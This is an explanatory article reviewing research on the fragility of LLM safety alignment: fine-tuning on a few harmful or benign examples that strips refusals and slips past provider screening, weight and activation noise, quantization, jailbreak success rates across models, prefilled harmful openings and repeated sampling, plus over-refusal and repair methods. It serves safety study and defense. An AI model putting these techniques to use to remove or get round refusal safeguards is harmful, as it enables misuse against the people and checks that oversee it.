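# Why safety alignment in large language models is fragile, and how well safety patches repair it

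## What is safety alignment, and what makes it fragile?

Safety alignment is the training, after pretraining, that teaches a large language model to refuse harmful requests. Its effects are easy to undo. A little further training, or compression to save memory, can remove much of a model's refusal behavior while the model still writes code and summarizes documents about as well as before. Aligned models also refuse some harmless requests. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these two faults. They have also proposed a range of "safety patches," which are additions to a finished model that correct when it refuses, without a second round of alignment training.

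### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps. If "I" has a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "cannot" 0.95 after that and "help" 0.98 after that, then the opening "I cannot help" has a probability of about 0.84. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, and training has to make it likely. (Reasoning models write out some deliberation first, but they do that in tokens too.)

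Pretraining sets the model's initial probabilities. The developer has the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model to make the true next token more probable. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a version of that model that was trained further, answers in two sentences and stops.

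Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *Addition by Subtraction* that the web text also contains abuse, insecure code and instructions for hurting people, and that models can reproduce all of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two base models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The aligned chat versions of these models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1%, respectively. These are old, small models, but the gap gives an idea of how much safety alignment reduces harmful answers when nobody interferes with it.

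The simplest way to teach refusal is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests together with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For safety, the data mix harmful requests that get refusals with harmless requests that get help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity to minimize as

L = α · Σ loss(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ loss(answer | harmless request)

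where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text. A refusal with probability 0.1 costs 2.30 and one with probability 0.9 costs 0.11, so minimizing the loss makes refusals more likely. The coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. A larger α favors safety and may cost utility, meaning how well the model does ordinary tasks. The amount of safety data matters in a similar way. An earlier project, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, which *RISA* (2026) discusses, found that a small amount improves safety and that too much makes the model refuse safe prompts.

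Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Lambert stresses that RLHF also teaches the model what to avoid, which SFT on good examples cannot do directly.

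The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score too hard starts to produce rubbish. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Suppose that the first token of an answer can only be "I" or "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Two identical distributions give zero. The order matters, since swapping the two models gives about 1.36. Qi and colleagues computed KL divergence separately at each token position to see where in an answer alignment had changed the model.

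Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. It uses the same kind of pairs, for safety typically a refusal (the chosen answer) and a harmful reply (the rejected one), and trains the language model on them directly. The loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls the strength of the preference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful reply, the bracket becomes ln 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. Many open models have used DPO, which takes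 less compute than RLHF and is easier to get working.

The choice among such methods does not seem to determine how robust the refusals are. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with written-out safety reasoning, and a relative of DPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. No method met all three of the study's goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety gains that do not reduce capability, and behavior that small edits can correct.

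### Fragility and imbalance

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that because refusal is learned, later updates or altered prompts may weaken it. Models forget other things as well, so safety alignment is called *fragile* only when a change causes a large loss of refusal and leaves utility almost as it was. The second condition excludes changes that damage the whole model, such as scrambling half of its weights, which would stop it from refusing but also from producing sentences. The word "almost" leaves some room for argument. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe the loss of utility from deleting a model's refusal-related neurons as negligible when they introduce the problem, but when they explain their own method, they grant that the deletion also weakens the model on unrelated tasks.

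*Imbalance* is a separate fault, in which a model answers some harmful requests and also refuses some harmless ones. A common example of needless refusal (over-refusal) is a model that won't tell a programmer how to kill a Python process. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) described current models as "fragile and imbalanced" and proposed SafePatching, a single repair meant to improve safety, reduce needless refusals and preserve utility. A model can easily do both, and simply making it refuse more or less often reduces one problem but worsens the other.

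Three kinds of change can expose the fragility of safety alignment. First, a user can change the prompt, wording a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. This is called a jailbreak, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model as before. Second, someone can train the model further, which changes it for everyone who uses that copy. They may intend harm and train it on harmful answers, or they may be a customer of a fine-tuning service who uploads harmless medical or legal text. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contain no harmful examples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also separates jailbreaks from harmful fine-tuning. Third, whoever deploys the model may compress it to fit cheaper hardware, without intending to change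 its behavior.

### Weights, updates and compression

Further training and compression both change the weights, the numbers that a network multiplies its inputs by. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them, arranged in matrices. The *weight update* from a round of training is the weights after training minus the weights before. If a weight goes from 0.50 to 0.47, its update is −0.03. Updates can be stored, scaled and added, and many safety patches rely on this. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model, subtract the original weights and use the difference as the patch. Multiplying a patch by a number, called the *repair strength*, before adding it to the weights makes it stronger or weaker. At a repair strength of 0.5, an update of −0.03 changes the weight by −0.015.

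Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight, so the update is as big as the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the update of a matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 update is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Together these have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many. The restriction limits which updates are possible. At rank 1, every row of the update must be a multiple of the same row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). In practice LoRA is often good enough despite this limit, and it needs far fewer computing resources than full-parameter fine-tuning.

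Quantization, the form of compression that matters most here, stores each weight at lower precision. With four bits per weight, there are only 16 possible values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.47 rounds back to 0.5, erasing the update. Real networks spread what they learn over many weights, so this example proves nothing about them, but it shows how rounding could disturb a small adjustment without any further training.

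### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

The standard measurement is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 33 of 330 requests, its ASR is 10%. Despite the name, ASR doesn't require an attack, and much of the work on fine-tuning measures it with plain harmful requests. Some papers instead report a *safety rate*, the share of answers that a judge rates safe, where higher is better.

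Having people judge each answer is slow and expensive. A keyword judge is a cheaper alternative. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) defines one that counts an answer as a success for the attacker if it is at least ten characters long, is not an error or block message from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This kind of judge is free and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it makes predictable mistakes. It counts an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and a refusal in unusual words as compliance.

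A model judge is another language model, or a smaller classifier, that reads the answer and assesses its content. It can catch an answer that apologizes and then complies, but it may misjudge harder cases. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), agreement between every pair of model judges was above chance but only moderate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four well-known judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than a coin toss.

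The answers behind that second result came mostly from deliberate attacks, and people labeled only those that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore overrepresents difficult cases and leaves out any harmful answers the fifth judge missed. According to the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of the flagged answers harmless, although the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped. If the counts are right, more than three quarters of the flags were false. Judges probably do better on plain requests and plain refusals, but this study gives no reason to trust small differences.

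Errors would matter less if they fell evenly on all models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when they do not. On average,

measured ASR = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true ASR) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − true ASR)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look safer. For example, two models might both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, the measured ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the measured ASR is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models. A safety patch that changes a model's style of answering could produce a similar gap between the ASR measured before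 the patch and after it.

The test can also mislead. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Some studies also sample many answers per request and count a success if any one of them is harmful. A request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of counting as a success over 392 tries, the number one well-known study used. ASRs are therefore best compared within a single study that kept its prompts, judge and number of tries fixed. A low ASR alone doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Seth and colleagues therefore also measure capability and separately report refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

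### The two jobs of a safety patch

A safety patch can *improve* the released model or *restore* refusals that it later lost through fine-tuning or compression. Unlike improvement, restoration (also called realignment) has a natural target, the model before the damage. It succeeds if refusals return and the model keeps what the user gained, such as a new skill or smaller size. Many of the weight-editing methods that Seth and colleagues catalog use a *safety vector*, the weights of an aligned model minus those of its base, and can apply it to a damaged model in seconds.

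Making a model safer than it has ever been requires an outside source of safer behavior, because no earlier version was safer. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) used the answers of a second, safer model to train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens. The prefix goes in front of every input and leaves the patched model's weights unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, it adds 0.003% to the number of parameters.

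The main obstacles to repeating alignment are money and time. In Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025*, Lambert roughly estimates that everything after pretraining cost $10–20 million for Llama 2 in 2023 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 a year later. Teaching refusal accounts for only part of that cost. But repeating the process is also harder than these totals suggest, since Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. Arif and colleagues note that vendors usually release major versions once or twice a year, which is a long wait for a customer with a known safety gap.

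The model's maker may not be involved at all when damage happens after release. Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find and repair the damage, because it is in that developer's copy, not in the released model. But that developer is unlikely to have anywhere near the 1.4 million preference pairs used to train Llama 2. Redoing the fine-tuning with safeguards is sometimes possible, but it means training twice. *Q-realign* (2026) avoids this by restoring refusals during quantization, a step many deployers would carry out anyway.

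## How little does it take to weaken refusal?

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI had recently opened the model to fine-tuning by customers. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, on the ten examples. They went through the examples five times, updating the weights once each time. Much of the later research on fragility starts from these results.

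### Fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data

The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. None of the requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the ASRs below count only answers that scored 5, which excludes partial compliance. The researchers also scored 400 answers themselves. When they reduced the scores to "harmful" or "not harmful", they agreed well with GPT-4 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

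Qi and colleagues tried three kinds of training data. The first paired harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was a set of ten conversations they wrote, which contained nothing harmful but were meant to weaken refusal. The third was public datasets that people train on to make models more useful. They used Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images.

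| Training data | ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 conversations without harmful content (worst result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

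The starting values differ because the datasets came with different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

When GPT-4 screened the training data, it flagged all 100 harmful examples but none of the ten conversations. OpenAI's own screening let both sets through. The researchers told OpenAI about this before publishing, so the service may have changed since.

Training on the 100 harmful examples removed nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal but left most of its utility, which is a clear case of fragility. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 7.46. Training on Alpaca reduced the score further, to 6.68, but weakened refusal less. Qi and colleagues did not find the Alpaca drop surprising, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had already received better training than Alpaca provides. A real customer would usually want a narrower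 skill that MT-Bench does not measure.

Adding refusals to the training data helped, but didn't fully restore the original model's safety. Mixing 100 refusals with the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate (ASR) from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 250 refusals lowered the ASR from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 was no better, at 22.1%.

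Later work suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data need not do much damage. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and measured an ASR of about 16% with a keyword judge. They brought this below 5%, with similar utility, by changing ordinary training settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples each update averages over). Training on another general dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage, with an ASR of 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. But Qi and colleagues had used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2 in their harmless runs, so a customer who follows those recommendations can still weaken the model's refusals.

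In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested three newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and described the damage from existing harmless datasets as comparatively modest. But the choice of data can make a large difference. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), specially selected harmless recordings raised the ASR of audio models from single digits to as much as 87%. An ordinary customer should probably expect some loss of refusal, but its size is hard to predict without testing the finished model. That test may also be less dependable than it was before fine-tuning, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent.

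### Random noise

Adding random noise to a model's weights tests whether refusal survives changes not designed to affect it. Unlike fine-tuning, noise doesn't move the weights in a direction that depends on the data. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with no further training.

They added noise in two places, the weights and the activations. Weight noise changes every weight by a random amount from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of width σ. They used σ values of 1, 1.5 and 2, presumably in some scaled unit, since noise of that literal size would swamp a typical weight. Activation noise leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Its size, α, is measured relative to the normal variation in the activations, so at α =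 0.10 the noise is a tenth as large as that variation.

The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set. Three judges assessed the answers: HarmBench's own classifier, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3, and a keyword judge. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Noise | Accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, keyword judge |
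|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, σ = 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weights, σ = 1.5 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weights, σ = 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activations, α = 0.05 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activations, α = 0.08 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activations, α = 0.10 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activations, α = 0.12 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

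Noise clearly weakens refusal, but it also weakens the model's other abilities. At α = 0.08, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly doubles while accuracy falls by seven points, which is some evidence of fragility. At α = 0.12, accuracy has fallen by 16 points, so it is hard to call the weaker refusal a specific loss of safety. This evidence is much less clear than the result from 100 harmful examples.

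The judges' scores also diverge as the noise grows, probably because a badly damaged model writes garbled answers that contain no refusal but are useless. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues quantized both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to four bits, after which it could hardly predict ordinary text. Its ASR was 100% according to the keyword judge and 0% according to HarmBench's classifier.

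Moderate noise (α = 0.10) barely changed Qwen2's ASR, which went from 29.7% to 30.4% by HarmBench's classifier. But Qwen2 had much less refusal to weaken, since its ASR started at nearly three times Llama's.

### Training against noise

Liu and colleagues propose to make refusal more robust with *zeroth-order* training. Ordinary (first-order) training computes a gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and then moves the weights the opposite way. Zeroth-order training finds its updates by trial:

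1. Draw a random number for every weight. Together, these numbers are a direction v.
2. Measure the loss f twice, once with the weights θ shifted to θ + βv and once with them shifted to θ − βv. The constant β is small.
3. Compute g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β).
4. Change the weights to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

For a model with two weights, a direction v of (1, −2) and a β of 0.01, losses of 0.52 and 0.50 make the fraction 0.02/0.02 = 1, so g is (1, −2). With η at 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.02, which moves the model toward the side where the loss was lower.

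This is a slow way to train a network with billions of weights, because a random direction is mostly irrelevant to the task. But there's a reason to think that it helps against noise. Averaged over many directions, the steps reduce the average loss in a neighborhood around the current weights, whereas ordinary training looks only at the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap for noise of size ρ:

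gap(θ) = average of f(θ + ρv) over random v − f(θ)

If the loss on the safety data is 0.2 at the trained weights and 0.9 on average at nearby weights, the gap is 0.7, and noise in the weights will do a lot of damage. Under some smoothness conditions, one sufficiently small zeroth-order step provably reduces the expected gap if ordinary training has already reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero. Real training rarely reaches such a point, and the proof does not establish that the reduction is large.

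The full method has three stages. Liu and colleagues first run 100 steps of ordinary safety alignment on 800 examples. They then look for the layers (the successive blocks of the network) where disturbances do the most harm. They add noise to one layer at a time, then separately quantize one layer at a time, and record how much the loss on safety data rises. Each layer's score is a weighted sum of the two increases. Finally, they run ten zeroth-order steps that change only the highest-scoring layers (four in Llama).

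Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. With noise at α = 0.10, the attack success rate against Llama, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, fell from 25.7% to 21.1% after the 100 ordinary steps and to 19.9% after the zeroth-order steps. Without noise, it fell from 10.7% to 6.7%, then rose to 7.0%. If the test has 300 requests, as the printed rates suggest, the zeroth-order steps changed the number of successful attacks by about four with noise and one without. The largest improvement came under four-bit quantization of weights and activations, where the rate as judged by Llama Guard fell from 25.0% to 17.7%.

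Chance could account for the smaller differences. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. For 18–28% of the prompts, a model refused under some combinations and complied under others. An average over hundreds of prompts varies much less than that, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence. The zeroth-order stage added only 152 seconds to 1,147 seconds of ordinary training, though, and used about a third of the peak memory.

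### How much models differ under hostile prompts

Hostile prompts are a different test from fine-tuning and noise, because they leave the weights unchanged. A model could in principle be robust to one kind of stress and not another. For instance, if many weights contribute to refusal, random errors may largely cancel out, while fine-tuning can still push all of those weights the same way. The largest recent comparison under hostile prompts didn't include either of the two models in the noise study, so we can't tell from these studies whether the same models withstand all three. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides a common benchmark for fine-tuning and other tampering, which should make at least part of the comparison easier.

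*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 open models under hostile prompts. The models come from 13 families and have 3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on five sets of harmful requests, some of which used known jailbreaks (56 kinds in all), and added four hostile conditions of their own. They ranked the models by taking each model's worst result on each set and averaging the five.

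OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was the safest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The weakest families were Seed-OSS, Mistral-v0.3 and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. Good behavior under milder conditions did not reliably predict behavior in the worst case. Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct's ASR rose from 0.6% to 96.5% under the most effective hostile condition. Commercial models varied as widely. On AdvBench, one of the five sets, GPT-5.2's ASR was 0.19% under hostile prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 1.5% to 75.8%.

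Size did not explain the ranking. Larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-distilled families the larger models did worse. Newer models were not always safer either, as three models from the second half of 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024.

Li and colleagues give more weight to reasoning and to the training after pretraining. The three safest models all reason before they answer, but this is weak evidence that reasoning made them safer, because the model families also differ in their safety data and in much else. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is fairer, and in those comparisons the benefit depended on the prompts. Under the most effective hostile condition, GPT-OSS-120B had an ASR of 0% on AdvBench with reasoning and 35.2% without it. On another set of prompts, without the four added conditions,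 four models averaged 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without. But those figures count a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, and the judge sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. Counting final answers alone, the average with reasoning was 10.8%.

The evidence on later training is closer to what Qi and colleagues found. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning existing models on reasoning generated by its larger model, R1, to improve their reasoning. The distilled models were consistently less safe than the originals. After distillation, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% under one of the hostile conditions.

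## Why does refusal depend on the first few words of an answer?

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples removed most of its refusals, which suggests that refusal depends on something small. In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends mainly on how an answer begins. In what they called *shallow alignment*, safety training changes the probabilities of the first few tokens but leaves those of later tokens almost as they were in the base model.

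Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

### What an opening can do

The researchers tested how much effect such phrases have on their own by supplying them to base models and letting the models continue. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

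| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models imitate what people write, and people who apologize and decline rarely go on to give full instructions. A base model that starts its answer with a refusal will therefore probably keep refusing. This means a developer could get most of the measured safety just by making a few words of refusal more likely at the start of an answer.

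That doesn't prove that real safety alignment works this way, so Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of aligned and base models on the same harmful answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence for Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 further on.

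Alignment training changes later tokens only weakly, which matters when an answer starts badly. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 such tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. Even then it avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases, so its alignment did not depend only on the opening. Earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found that the effects of chat training in general also fade as an answer gets longer.

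Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 fine-tuning study. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens, where the model predicted a refusal but the data contained compliance. The gradients there were therefore large, and the predictions for those tokens changed most.

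Harmless data had a similar early effect. Ten steps on Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, raised the ASR to 22.1%. Completing the training, which took more than 600 steps, raised it only to 25.5%.

### Repeated sampling

If safety depends mostly on how an answer opens, an occasional bad opening can let harmful content through. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting an answer with something other than a refusal. Over 50 independent samples, the chance that at least one starts this way is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If half of such openings lead to harmful answers, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 39%.

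More training of the usual kind can shrink the 2% but not eliminate it. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) treats RLHF and DPO as reweighting the answers a model could already give. One such reweighting multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β a constant, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before remains possible. Reducing the probability is still worthwhile, because at 0.02% per sample, the chance of at least one non-refusing opening in 50 samples is only about 1%.

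### Why training changes later tokens so little

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.8 to 0.0008 therefore makes the whole answer a thousand times less likely, even if the later tokens' probabilities stay the same. Ordinary training objectives don't separately reward lowering those later probabilities too.

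The training data also give the model little reason to learn to refuse partway through an answer. People who write examples for SFT don't naturally write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. Preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies mostly in the early tokens.

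*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal explanation of this dependence for SFT and DPO. *Autoregressive consistency* is a model's tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. The strict definition requires that, for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

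SFT changes the first few words of a refusal more than the later ones, because the base model can largely finish a refusal once it has begun. A model computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits. If the desired token has probability p, the gradient of the SFT loss pushes its logit up with a strength of 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.05 in the base model, which gives a push of 0.95. If a later word already has a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01.

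The theorem extends this argument to many updates. It assumes strict consistency on the training answers, both refusals and harmful ones. It also assumes that the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights, and that the weights don't move far in total. For K updates with a learning rate η and gradients no larger than G, the limit is

η · K · G ≤ (√(ε + δ) − √ε) / α

where δ is the largest permitted change in the late predictions and α is a constant that depends on the smoothness of the network. Under these conditions, the late predictions stay within δ of the base model's throughout training, while the gradient remains concentrated on the early tokens.

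Real models are much less consistent than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. As the researchers point out, 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, but a token with that probability still gets a substantial push of 0.5. With δ at 0.1, the limit on movement also tightens, from 0.23/α when ε is 0.01 to 0.07/α when ε is 0.5. The theorem gives a plausible reason why early tokens change more, but it doesn't establish that real training must leave the later ones almost untouched.

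Bach and colleagues emphasize position itself more. In their account, the gradient is weaker for later tokens because they depend on longer contexts, which dilute the signal. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive signals from many parts of the loss. Safety training therefore remains incomplete later in an answer.

Bach and colleagues measure incomplete learning by counting *base-favored tokens*, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from position 15 onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They were most common at the early positions, where training had the most effect, which is odd for a sign of incomplete learning. The researchers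 attribute the early tokens to competition between old and new preferences and the late ones to weak gradients, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

If distance from the start weakens learning, even a surprising token should have little effect late in an answer, whereas if the model's confidence weakens learning, a surprising token should have a large effect wherever it occurs. A refusal after a stretch of harmful text is surprising in this way, and training on such examples does change the model substantially at later positions. This favors the consistency account, but it isn't a direct test, and both causes could operate at once.

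Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover RLHF, but *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives a related result for it. At each position, the training signal depends on whether the choice of token affects how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Suppose that after "I cannot", 1% of answers turn out harmful whichever token comes next. The choice of that token then doesn't affect the expected harm, so its position contributes no gradient.

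Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them, seems too strong for real networks. All positions share the same weights, so an update due to the first token can also change later predictions. How developers organize training matters too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training had reduced the log-probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with training in stages. These correspond to reductions in probability by factors of about 27 and 8,100 per token, so even the baseline had some effect well beyond the opening.

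### Training a model to turn back

One remedy in the 2024 paper is to train the model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Half of the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately. The other half, they put 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers.

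| ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimized hostile prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampled answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning on Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

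Utility fell only slightly. The share of answers that the judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the ASR after harmful fine-tuning was still very high, at 55.2%.

Young's analysis suggests why recovery training helps. Penalizing a model for failing to switch to a refusal adds a constant to the log-odds of a refusal word at positions where the ordinary training objective provides no signal. If such a word has a 1% chance of appearing, adding 5 to its log-odds raises that chance to about 60%.

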